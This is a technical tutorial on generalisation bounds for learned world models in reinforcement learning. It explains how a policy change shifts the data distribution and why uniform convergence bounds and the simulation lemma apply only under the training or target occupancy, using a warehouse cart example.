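# Generalisation bounds for learned world models when the policy changes the data distribution

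## World models, policies and the distributions they produce

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state, and often a reward, from the current state and an action. Engineers train world models on records of past behaviour, then use them to choose or judge new behaviour. For example, a robot can try a route in the model before driving it. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in which they test actions before taking them.

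A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits a learned predictor's average error on fresh data, given its error on the training data, provided that both come from the same source. This condition may not hold when a world model is used to find a better way of acting than the one that produced its training data, because acting differently leads to different situations. The bound then applies to the model's average error over the situations in which the training data were collected, but the user needs the average over the situations that the new way of acting leads to. Working out how far apart these averages can be requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time.

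### States, actions, policies and returns

The *state* of a cart that carries boxes around a warehouse is everything about the present that affects what happens next, namely the cart's position, heading, speed and load. Position alone is not enough, because two carts that start at the same position but move at different speeds will be in different places a second later. An *action* is whatever the controller can choose, such as a wheel speed and a steering angle.

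At each time step, the cart is in some state $s$, the controller picks an action $a$, and the cart moves to a next state $s'$. The triple $(s,a,s')$ is a *transition*. The *dynamics* of the environment, $P(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability of each next state. On a wet floor, a command to brake might stop the cart nine times in ten and otherwise let it slide. The dynamics are deterministic if each state and action allow only one next state.

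A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the action, or a probability for each action, in each state. "Take the shortest free aisle to the packing station" is a policy, and so is "take the shortest free aisle, but avoid the ramp". The designer can change the policy, but the dynamics are a property of the warehouse.

Each step also brings a *reward*, a number that scores what happened, for example 1 when the cart delivers a box and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, the *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps that the sum covers, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later:

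$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t .$$

A cart whose runs last 50 steps has a horizon of 50. With $\gamma = 1$, a delivery adds the same amount to the return whenever it happens, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery at $t = 40$ adds only about 0.67.

### Where a policy spends its time

Run a policy many times and count how often each pair of state and action comes up. The proportions are the policy's *occupancy distribution*. For runs of fixed length (*episodes*) it is

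$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

If a cart waits at the packing station for 10 of the 50 steps in every episode, the state "at the packing station" paired with the action "wait" has an occupancy of 0.2.

For tasks without a natural end, *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a policy's state-action distribution in two ways, as a plain average over an ever longer run and as a discounted average, $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and weights rescaled to sum to one, the first five steps of a 50-step episode carry about 41% of the weight and the last five less than 0.4%. Without discounting, each group carries 10%. The average error under the discounted distribution can therefore be tiny even if the model is wrong throughout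 the last steps of every run.

Occupancy depends on the policy and the dynamics together. In a process that has settled into steady proportions, the share of time spent in each state satisfies a recursion, which *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses to analyse how recorded data come to differ:

$$d^\pi(s') = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

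The time spent in $s'$ is the time spent in each possible predecessor multiplied by the chance that the policy and the dynamics lead from there to $s'$, summed over all predecessors. A different choice in one state therefore changes the share of time spent in every state beyond it. The paper's example is a policy that never opens doors. It may visit every room thoroughly when the doors are open, but it stays in one room when they are closed. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* also varied the policy while keeping the environment fixed. Across six small environments, data from expert policies contained fewer distinct state-action pairs, on average, than data from random policies.

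### What the model learns, and from whose behaviour

Here, $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ denotes the learned model's prediction and $P$ denotes the true dynamics. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines world models in a way that allows for real sensors, which rarely show the full state. Under this definition, a world model turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state. From that state and a proposed action, it predicts the next internal state, the next observation, the reward and, where relevant, a safety cost or the end of the episode. The definition covers models that generate video as well as models that track only a few numbers. It excludes a bare policy, which maps situations to actions and predicts nothing, and a value function, which estimates future return as a single number without predicting the intermediate steps.

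The *logging policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that generated the training data. The *training distribution* $\rho$ is the distribution from which the recorded state-action pairs were drawn. If the records are complete runs of a single logging policy, $\rho$ is that policy's occupancy distribution. Often $\rho$ mixes the distributions of several policies. *Live in the Moment* (2022) treats the common case in which a model learns from a succession of past policies while it serves the current one. Its analysis of the current policy uses the prediction error averaged over the state-action pairs which that policy visits. The *target policy* is the policy whose behaviour the model helps to predict, choose or check.

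A predictor fitted to records estimates what tended to follow when somebody took action $a$, but a controller needs a prediction of what would follow if it took $a$ itself. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states that the first can be treated as the second only if the data contain the action often enough in the situation concerned and there is a valid causal argument. Suppose that drivers slowed the cart whenever the floor was wet, and that nobody logged the wetness. The records would then link slow driving with skidding, and a controller using a model trained on them might speed up to avoid skidding. Recording the state of the floor removes this confusion, but it doesn't help with actions that rarely appear in the records.

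### Three uses, and what each asks of the model

Wang and colleagues distinguish between using a model for planning, for learning from imagination, and for evaluation. One method can serve several of these purposes. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) applies the same approach to planning in the game Flappy Bird and to training a policy on imagined play in Atari Boxing, with a separate model for each. These uses query the model at different state-action pairs, so different errors matter for each use.

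In planning, the controller starts from the cart's actual state, simulates many candidate sequences of actions in the model, and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as optimising actions over simulated trajectories. The starting states come from the real warehouse, the later states from the model, and the actions from the search procedure. A planner that compares 500 routes queries the model along all 500, though the cart never follows most of them. An error on a rejected route does harm only if that route was actually the best. Together, the planner and model determine an action in each state, so they form a policy with its own occupancy distribution.

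Training in imagination uses the world model to improve a policy instead of searching afresh for each action. The method in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) starts each simulated run (a *rollout*) from a state encoded from real experience. The current policy chooses every action, the model supplies every next state, and the method improves the policy on the result. The new policy then collects more data in the real environment. Early in a rollout, the states resemble recorded ones, though the actions may not. Later states and actions depend on where the current policy leads inside the model, which changes with each update. Once trained, the policy may run without the model, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can keep biases from imagined experience.

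Evaluation uses the world model to estimate how well a fixed policy would perform. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives WorldEval as its clearest example, a system that ranks different robot policies, and different saved versions of one policy, entirely in simulation. Each policy produces its own distribution of queries to the model, so ranking ten policies involves ten distributions. A model can be accurate on nine of them and still get the ranking wrong because it is badly wrong on the tenth.

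In each of these uses, the simulated states come from $\hat P$, while the real cart will drive under $P$. *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses separate symbols for a policy's distribution in the true environment and in the learned one. The two distributions agree if the model is right wherever the policy goes. They can differ after a wrong prediction, because the simulated cart continues from a state the real cart is not in. "Occupancy distribution" without qualification means the one in the real environment. Planning and training in imagination select behaviour using the model's predictions, so they may favour behaviour whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

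### When the world changes and when only the policy does

The probability of a transition splits into three factors:

$$p(s,a,s') = d^\pi(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;P(s' \mid s,a).$$

In an *environmental shift*, the last factor changes. If somebody resurfaces the ramp, the same command from the same spot brings the cart to a different place. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a grid-world version in which stationary obstacles begin to move one cell per step. The predictions of a model trained before the change can fail even for the policy that produced its data.

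In a *policy-induced shift*, the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ changes, which changes the share of time spent in each state, $d^\pi(s)$, while the dynamics $P$ stay the same. Learned models are inaccurate for some states and actions, and the policy determines how often these occur. A model that matched $P$ at every state and action would be accurate under every policy.

A change in occupancy can come from a new policy or from a shift in the environment, which makes the same behaviour lead to different states. Comparing next states after the *same* state and action distinguishes the two. *OMPO* (2024), a method for learning under both kinds of shift, depends on this difference. With fixed dynamics, it is enough to compare how often two policies visit each state-action pair, but when the dynamics also vary, the comparison has to include the next state. The same 2026 taxonomy lists a borderline case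 in which the agent starts from the right side of the grid instead of the bottom and nothing else changes, including the dynamics and the policy. For a world model, the effect is like that of a new policy, because the correct predictions stay the same but are needed in different proportions.

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a change of policy can shift the states given to the model as well as the actions. The cart may issue an unfamiliar command in a familiar aisle, or a familiar command in a part of the building where the logged carts almost never went. The first can lead to the second, since one unusual turn at a junction can put the cart on a long stretch of ordinary driving in unfamiliar surroundings.

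### A cart, a ramp and two averages

In this example, the cart's dynamics are deterministic and never change, its recorded state is complete, and every episode lasts 50 steps. The warehouse has a ramp that the logging policy nearly always avoided, so ramp steps make up only 1 in 10,000 logged transitions. This would happen, for instance, if one logged episode in 1,000 crossed the ramp and each crossing took five steps. A new policy takes a shorter route that crosses the ramp in every episode and spends 5 of its 50 steps there.

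The learned model treats the ramp as level floor, so it predicts the wrong next state on every ramp step and the right one everywhere else. Each prediction starts from the real cart's current state, so mistakes don't carry over from one step to the next. If the error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the average error is the share of time the cart spends on the ramp.

| State-action pairs drawn from | Share on the ramp | Share elsewhere | Average error of the model |
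|---|---|---|---|
| The logged data | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| The new policy's occupancy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that both policies divide their time on the ramp among its state-action pairs in the same proportions, and likewise for their time in the rest of the warehouse. The two distributions then differ only in the share of time spent on the ramp. Real routes would violate this assumption, since a cart that uses the ramp also spends more time in the aisles at either end of it.

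Both averages are correct for the same model in the same warehouse. The model averages one wrong prediction per 200 episodes on the logged distribution and five per episode under the new policy, which is a thousand times as many.

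## What a uniform convergence bound promises, and for which distribution

An engineer can compute a world model's error on its training data exactly, but has to infer its expected error on fresh transitions. This inference usually relies on *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability over the sample, training error is close to expected error for every model in a class at once. The simplest version covers a finite class of models and has a two-step proof.

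### From one fixed model to a whole class

Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of models that training can choose from. The loss $\ell(h;s,a,s')$ is a number between 0 and 1 that scores model $h$'s prediction against the next state that actually occurred. For the cart, it is the 0-or-1 error from the ramp example. The training data are $n$ independent transitions, each with a state-action pair from $\rho$ and a next state from the true dynamics $P$. The training error and the expected error are

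$$\hat L_n(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h;s_i,a_i,s'_i),\qquad L_\rho(h)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho,\;s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\ell(h;s,a,s')\big].$$

Take one model, fixed before anybody looks at the data. Its $n$ losses are independent draws with mean $L_\rho(h)$, so its training error is an ordinary sample average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average lands far from its mean:

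$$\Pr\big(|\hat L_n(h)-L_\rho(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 transitions, the two errors of this one model are within about 0.016 of each other with probability 99%.

Training, however, uses the data to pick a model with a low training error, and that error may be low by luck. Suppose a million models each predict correctly half the time and make their mistakes independently. On 20 transitions, each has about a one in a million chance of getting everything right, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 61%. Training would then select a model with a training error of 0 and an expected error of 0.5.

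The second step deals with this selection. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any model in the class has a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $2|\mathcal H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

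$$|\hat L_n(h)-L_\rho(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a million models, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the margin on the right-hand side is about 0.031. Going from one model to a million less than doubles the margin, because it depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Halving the margin requires four times as many transitions.

Models that make no mistakes on the training data have a tighter bound. A fixed model with an expected error of at least $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ transitions right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-n\varepsilon}$. The union bound implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model with zero training error has an expected error below $\ln(|\mathcal H|/\delta)/n$. With the same numbers, this bound is 0.0018.

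### Where the training distribution enters

Writing $\rho$ wherever the bound depends on it gives

$$\Pr_{D\sim\rho^n}\Big[\text{for every }h\in\mathcal H:\ |\hat L_D(h)-L_\rho(h)|\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

$D$ is the sample, whose state-action pairs come from $\rho$, and the expected error $L_\rho(h)$ is also an average over $\rho$. "With high probability" refers to repeated draws of whole datasets from $\rho$. If many teams each collected 10,000 transitions this way, the bound would fail for at most about one team in a hundred. The 99% is not the chance that the model's next prediction is right or that a new policy will be safe to run.

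Hoeffding's inequality bounds the likely gap between a sample average and the mean of the distribution that produced the sample. It no longer applies if we replace $L_\rho(h)$ with $L_{d^\pi}(h)$, the model's expected error under a target policy's occupancy distribution, because the recorded losses don't have that mean. Collecting more data from $\rho$ doesn't fix this, because it only brings the training error closer to $L_\rho(h)$, however far that is from $L_{d^\pi}(h)$.

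### What "distribution-free" means

Textbooks call this bound *distribution-free* because $\rho$ doesn't appear in the margin. The margin is 0.031 whether the logged carts kept to two aisles or roamed the whole building. This is easy to misread as a guarantee for any distribution on which someone might later use the model. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers. What the proof establishes is that

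$$\text{for every }\rho:\quad \Pr_{D\sim\rho^n}\big[\text{for every }h:\ |\hat L_D(h)-L_\rho(h)|\le\varepsilon\big]\ge1-\delta .$$

Somebody first picks a distribution, which can be any distribution at all, and that distribution then supplies both the training data and the test. The misreading moves the choice of test distribution inside the brackets, after the sample:

$$\Pr_{D\sim\rho^n}\big[\text{for every }h\text{ and every }q:\ |\hat L_D(h)-L_q(h)|\le\varepsilon\big]\ge1-\delta .$$

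For almost any useful model class, low training error does not guarantee low expected error under every distribution $q$. A model that is wrong at even one state-action pair has an expected error of 1 under a $q$ that puts all its weight on that pair.

The union bound lets us put "for every $h$" inside the brackets, but it can't be extended to put "for every distribution" there too. It adds up the failure probabilities that Hoeffding's inequality gives for each model. Hoeffding's inequality gives no such probability for a model's error under $q$ when that error is estimated from data drawn from $\rho$, so the argument fails even for a single distribution that differs from $\rho$.

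### The cart's faulty model satisfies the bound

Suppose the model that treats the ramp as level floor, whose expected error on the logged distribution is 0.0001, belongs to a class of a million models, and the training data are 10,000 independent transitions. The bound would fail for this model only if its training error exceeded 0.031, which would take more than 300 ramp transitions in a sample that contains one on average. Under the new policy, the model's error is 0.1, more than three times that threshold. This doesn't contradict the bound, which limits only the gap between the training error and the expected error on logged transitions.

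The sample may not contain the ramp at all. The probability of this is

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37 .$$

In that case, the faulty model and a perfect one make the same predictions on every recorded transition, so both have zero training error, and minimising that error doesn't favour the perfect model. A single ramp transition in the data would expose the fault, although a training procedure that tolerates a few mistakes might still keep the faulty model.

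With about 184,000 transitions, the tighter bound for models without training mistakes guarantees with 99% probability that every model in the class with an expected error of 0.0001 or more gets at least one of those transitions wrong. This works only because the logging policy sometimes crosses the ramp. If it never did, no amount of its data would distinguish the two models.

### Classes with infinitely many models

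A neural network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so $\ln|\mathcal H|$ is infinite and the bound above is useless. But many settings of the weights lead to the same mistakes on any finite sample, so a measure of the class's complexity can replace the count of models.

When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size $d$ of the largest set of transitions on which the models in the class can produce all $2^d$ patterns of right and wrong predictions. A term of order $d\ln(n/d)$ then replaces $\ln|\mathcal H|$ in the bound. Since $d$ is a maximum over all sets of transitions, it doesn't depend on $\rho$, and the bound is still distribution-free in the sense above.

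*Rademacher complexity* measures how well the losses of some model in the class can match pure noise. Give each transition a random sign $\sigma_i$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, find the model whose losses agree best with the signs, and average the result:

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_{D\sim\rho^n}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h;s_i,a_i,s'_i)\Big].$$

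With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error of every model is then at most its training error plus $2\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. The outer average in the complexity $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)$ is over samples from $\rho$, as in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025), so the complexity depends on the training distribution.

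In the cart example, this effect is large for the class of all models that are right everywhere off the ramp and right or wrong in any pattern on it. Only the ramp transitions can help such a model match the signs, and about half of them have a plus sign. If no ramp state-action pair occurs twice in the sample, the complexity is half the ramp's share of the data, or 0.00005 under the logging policy and 0.05 under the new one. The complexity is small under the logging policy because the models differ only on the ramp, where there are almost no logged data. Applying a Rademacher bound to another policy therefore requires replacing the complexity term as well as the error.

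Some analyses avoid this dependence by taking the worst sample instead of the average one. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for joint embedding predictive architectures, which compress each observation into a short list of numbers and predict the next list instead of the next image. A longer list lets the model represent more of the dynamics but typically raises the Rademacher complexity, so one term in the bound falls as the list gets longer and another grows. The complexity term takes the worst case over samples, but the prediction risk is still an average over the distribution of observations used in pretraining.

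### Models that predict probabilities

If a braking cart stops nine times in ten and slides otherwise, a good model should predict those probabilities, so scoring each transition as right or wrong is too crude. The natural error at a state-action pair is the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states. *Maximum likelihood* selects the model that gives the recorded next states the highest probability.

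Suppose that the class $\mathcal P$ is finite and *realisable*, meaning that it contains the true dynamics. A classical result, which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) states for any conditional distribution, then bounds the error of the selected model $\hat P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\Big[D_H^2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]\le\frac{2\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n},$$

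where $D_H^2(p,q)=\sum_{s'}\big(\sqrt{p(s')}-\sqrt{q(s')}\big)^2$ is the squared *Hellinger distance*. The squared total variation distance is never larger than this, so the same bound applies to it. For a million models, 10,000 transitions and $\delta=0.01$, the average squared distance is at most 0.0037, which limits the average distance to about 0.061.

For independent transitions, the proof is short. Given a model $Q$, the ratio $\sqrt{Q(s'\mid s,a)/P(s'\mid s,a)}$ has mean $1-\tfrac12\mathbb E_\rho[D_H^2(Q,P)]$ when $(s,a)$ is drawn from $\rho$ and $s'$ from $P$. The product of these ratios over $n$ independent transitions therefore has mean at most $e^{-\frac n2\mathbb E_\rho[D_H^2(Q,P)]}$. Maximum likelihood can select $Q$ over the true model $P$ only if this product is at least 1. The product is non-negative, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most its mean.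 A union bound over the models completes the proof.

Realisability matters because the proof compares the selected model's likelihood with that of the true dynamics, and the selected model is guaranteed to do at least as well only if the true dynamics are among the candidates. The proof averages the ratio over the training distribution. If $Q$ differs from the true dynamics only on the ramp, the ratio is 1 on 9,999 of every 10,000 logged transitions, so the likelihood rarely distinguishes $Q$ from the true dynamics.

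If the class is misspecified, the bound acquires a term that more data cannot shrink. For a finite class $\mathcal G$, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a limit of

$$\frac{6\ln(2|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}+2\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ln\big(1+D_{\chi^2}(g^*\,\|\,g)\big)$$

on the squared Hellinger distance to the truth $g^*$. The chi-squared divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ is the average ratio of true to predicted probability, minus 1, with the average taken under the truth. Suppose that the best available cart model is perfect off the ramp but gives only 1% probability to what actually happens on it. With logged data, the extra term is about 0.02. With data from the new policy, it would be about 4.8, and since a squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, the bound would be empty. A class can therefore be nearly adequate for one policy's data and hopeless for another's.

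Papers on offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, often specify the distribution in their notation. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the squared total variation distance separately for each time step $h$, averaged over the state-action pairs that the logging policy (also called the "behaviour policy") visits at that step. The subscript under the expectation sign is the quickest place to check which distribution a theorem's error bound applies to.

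### When the data are steps of a trajectory

The proofs so far treat transitions as independent draws, but real logs consist of episodes, in which each step begins where the last one ended. The 10,000 cart transitions might come from 200 complete episodes. If one episode in 1,000 crosses the ramp, the chance that none of the 200 does so is $0.999^{200}\approx0.82$, compared with 0.37 for independent draws. The expected number of ramp transitions is one in both cases, but in the log each crossing produces five of them. As *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) explains, such a sample contains less information than the same number of independent data points would, because past observations partly predict the next one.

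The safest remedy is to count each episode as one data point. The model's average loss over an episode lies between 0 and 1, and the mean of this loss is the model's expected error under the logging policy's occupancy distribution. Separate episodes are independent if the logging policy stays fixed, so the finite-class bound applies with $n=200$, but its margin grows from 0.031 to 0.22.

This remedy fails for a single long run. The usual assumption there is *β-mixing*, which requires the coefficient $\beta(k)$ to fall to zero as $k$ grows. This coefficient measures, in total variation, the dependence between the process's past and its future when $k$ steps separate them. *Contrastive learning of strong-mixing continuous-time stochastic processes* (2021) describes the standard construction, which cuts the run into blocks and keeps every other one. The kept blocks are almost independent if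 they are long enough. *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples* (Barrera and Gobet, 2021) extends VC-type bounds to dependent data, with an additional error that depends on the β-mixing coefficients.

*Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) restates a bound by Mohri and Rostamizadeh that replaces $n$ with an effective sample size $\mu=n/(2a)$, where $a$ is the block length. A run of 10,000 steps with blocks of 50 counts as 100 observations. The bound also requires $\delta>4(\mu-1)\beta(a)$, so at $\delta=0.01$ the coefficient $\beta(50)$ must be below about $2.5\times10^{-5}$. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a simple case in which $\beta(k)$ is at most $C|\lambda|^k$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than 1. With $C=1$, $|\lambda|$ below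 about 0.81 would be enough. Nobody is likely to know the coefficient for a real warehouse, and *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* notes that it is difficult to estimate from the data.

The requirement can be far stricter. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which learns models for robot planning, bounds the error of models that fit every observed transition within an episode. The failure probability is $|\mathcal H|\big(e^{-m\varepsilon}+(m-1)\beta(k)\big)$, where $m$ is $n/k$ rounded down, so the size of the class multiplies the dependence term as well. With a million models, 10,000 steps, $k=50$ and a 1% failure probability split evenly between the two terms, the error limit is about 0.096, and $\beta(50)$ must be below $2.5\times10^{-11}$. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's bound avoids the factor of a million because it applies the blocking step once to the worst model in the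 class, not once to each model.

Discarding so much data is not always necessary. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023) proves a bound in which the mixing time, roughly how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its past, adds to the required sample size instead of multiplying it. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) shows that learning from a single trajectory achieves the optimal rate for independent data, apart from a boundary term that vanishes faster. Its bound requires a minimum amount of regularisation (a penalty on complicated fits), which excludes models that fit the training data exactly.

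Mixing may be unnecessary when there are many independent trajectories. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, point out that some processes, such as a periodic walking gait, never mix. They first bound the distance between the estimated and true distributions of whole trajectories, with the number of trajectories $m$ as the sample size. Close to the truth, this distance grows with the squared parameter error times the information that a trajectory carries about the parameters. If that information increases in proportion to the trajectory's length $T$, the squared parameter error shrinks as $1/(mT)$, where $mT$ is the total number of steps. For the cart, only episodes that cross the ramp carry information about a parameter that matters only there.

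Dependence also affects some parts of the learning problem more than others. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses the fact that, even within a single run, the next states after repeated visits to one state are independent draws from the same distribution, provided that the process keeps returning to that state. A long log therefore gives many independent samples of the dynamics in states the cart often revisits, but it is less informative about how often the cart would visit each state in another log.

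The maximum-likelihood bound in *FLAMBE* (2020), a method that explores an environment while learning a model of it, makes use of this and needs no mixing. It allows the distribution $\mathcal D_i$ of the $i$-th state-action pair to depend on everything that came before:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D_i}\Big[\big\|\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}^2\Big]\le2\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta).$$

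Dividing by $n$ gives the same 0.0037 as before, with no reduction for dependence. Within a run, the past already determines the current state, so the only randomness left in $\mathcal D_i$ is the logging policy's choice of action. The bound therefore limits the average error only at the states the logged cart reached, whereas a mixing bound limits it over the logging policy's long-run occupancy. If none of the 200 episodes crosses the ramp, every term in the sum is zero for the model that treats the ramp as level floor.

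## From one-step prediction error to error in a policy's predicted return

In an imagined rollout, unlike in the ramp example, one wrong prediction can make every later step start from the wrong state. To get from one-step error to error in the predicted return, we have to work out how much these mistakes can add up to over the rollout.

### The first wrong prediction

In a deterministic environment, start a real run and an imagined run from the same state under the same policy. If the policy randomises, give both runs the same random numbers. The two runs coincide until the model makes its first wrong prediction, so they separate within $H$ steps only if the real run visits a state-action pair where the model is wrong. By the union bound,

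$$\Pr(\text{separate within } H \text{ steps})\le\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Pr\big(\text{model wrong at }(s_t,a_t)\big)=H\,\varepsilon_\pi ,$$

where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the one-step error averaged over the occupancy distribution of the policy being run.

For the cart under the logging policy, this gives $50\times0.0001$, or 0.5% per episode. The true figure is 0.1%, because each crossing of the ramp produces five wrong predictions and the union bound counts all five. Under the new policy the formula gives 5, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Every episode then crosses the ramp and departs from its imagined version, but using the logged error would still give a figure of 0.5%.

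If the dynamics are random, the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions replaces the probability of a wrong prediction. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the predicted and true state distributions after $H$ steps then differ by at most $\min\{1,H\varepsilon\}$ in total variation. The proof proceeds by induction on the number of steps. Each step adds its own prediction error, and passing two distributions through the same true dynamics cannot increase the distance between them.

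### The simulation lemma

A limit on how often runs separate does not by itself limit the error in return, since a separation may change the return a lot or not at all. The standard result on returns is the *simulation lemma* from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They used it to decide when an exploring algorithm had visited a state often enough for its model of that state to be reliable. Their version requires every transition probability in every state to be accurate to the order of $(\epsilon/(NTG))^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error in return, $N$ the number of states, $T$ the number of steps and $G$ the largest possible return. With 1,000 states, 50 steps, a largest return of 50 and a tolerance of 1, that is about $10^{-13}$, ignoring constants.

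Later versions ask for much less. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return in the learned model. Assume that the rewards are known and non-negative, that both start from the same distribution of states, and that no return exceeds $V_{\max}$. In the form that Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses, the lemma is

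$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi_\gamma}\Big[\big\|\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1\Big].$$

Here $d^\pi_\gamma$ is the discounted occupancy distribution of the target policy in the real environment, and the $L_1$ distance is twice the total variation distance.

The proof follows a real run but scores it with the model's value function. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the return that the model predicts for $\pi$ from state $s$. By definition, it equals the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the state that the model predicts next:

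$$\hat V(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\hat V(s')\big].$$

Along any real run $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$, the sum $\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\hat V(s_t)-\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})\big)$ collapses to $\hat V(s_0)$, because each term cancels part of the one before it. Now take the expectation over real runs. The left-hand side of the collapsed sum contains the rewards, which add up to $J(\pi)$, and at each step a difference between two averages of $\hat V$, one over the model's next states and one over the real ones. The right-hand side is $\hat J(\pi)$. Hence

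$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi_\gamma}\Big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\hat V(s')\Big].$$

This is an exact identity. The difference inside the brackets is at most $V_{\max}$ times the $L_1$ distance, and $\gamma$ is at most 1, which gives the lemma. Subtracting the midpoint of its range from $\hat V$ halves the bound and leaves the difference unchanged, because both distributions sum to one.

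With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $V_{\max}$ is 100. If the expected $L_1$ error under the target policy is 0.001, the predicted return is off by at most $100/0.01\times0.001=10$ out of 100. Including the factors $\gamma$ and $1/2$ tightens the bound to 4.95. For a deterministic model in a deterministic environment, an $L_1$ error of 0.001 means one wrong prediction in 2,000 steps.

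Few datasets guarantee such accuracy. The most favourable case is when the training pairs come from the target policy's own discounted occupancy. In that case, with a million candidate models and 10,000 transitions, the bound for models without training mistakes limited the error to 0.0018, so the lemma limits the gap to about 18. For models that predict probabilities, the maximum-likelihood bound limited the average total variation distance to 0.061. The lemma then limits the gap to about 600, which is uninformative because the return cannot exceed 100. Reducing this limit to 10 would take about 36 million transitions.

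For episodes of fixed length, *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) states the same lemma as a sum over steps, again averaged over the target policy's real visits. If the cart carries one box per episode, so that the return is 0 or 1, each wrong prediction adds at most 1 to the gap. The gap under the logging policy is then at most 0.005 deliveries per episode. Under the new policy the bound is 5, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1.

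The identity often gives a much smaller error than the bound, because a wrong prediction matters only if it changes the predicted value. A model that treats the ramp as level floor may place the cart half a metre too far along its route without affecting whether it delivers. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static still predicts every policy's return perfectly, even though it predicts observations badly.

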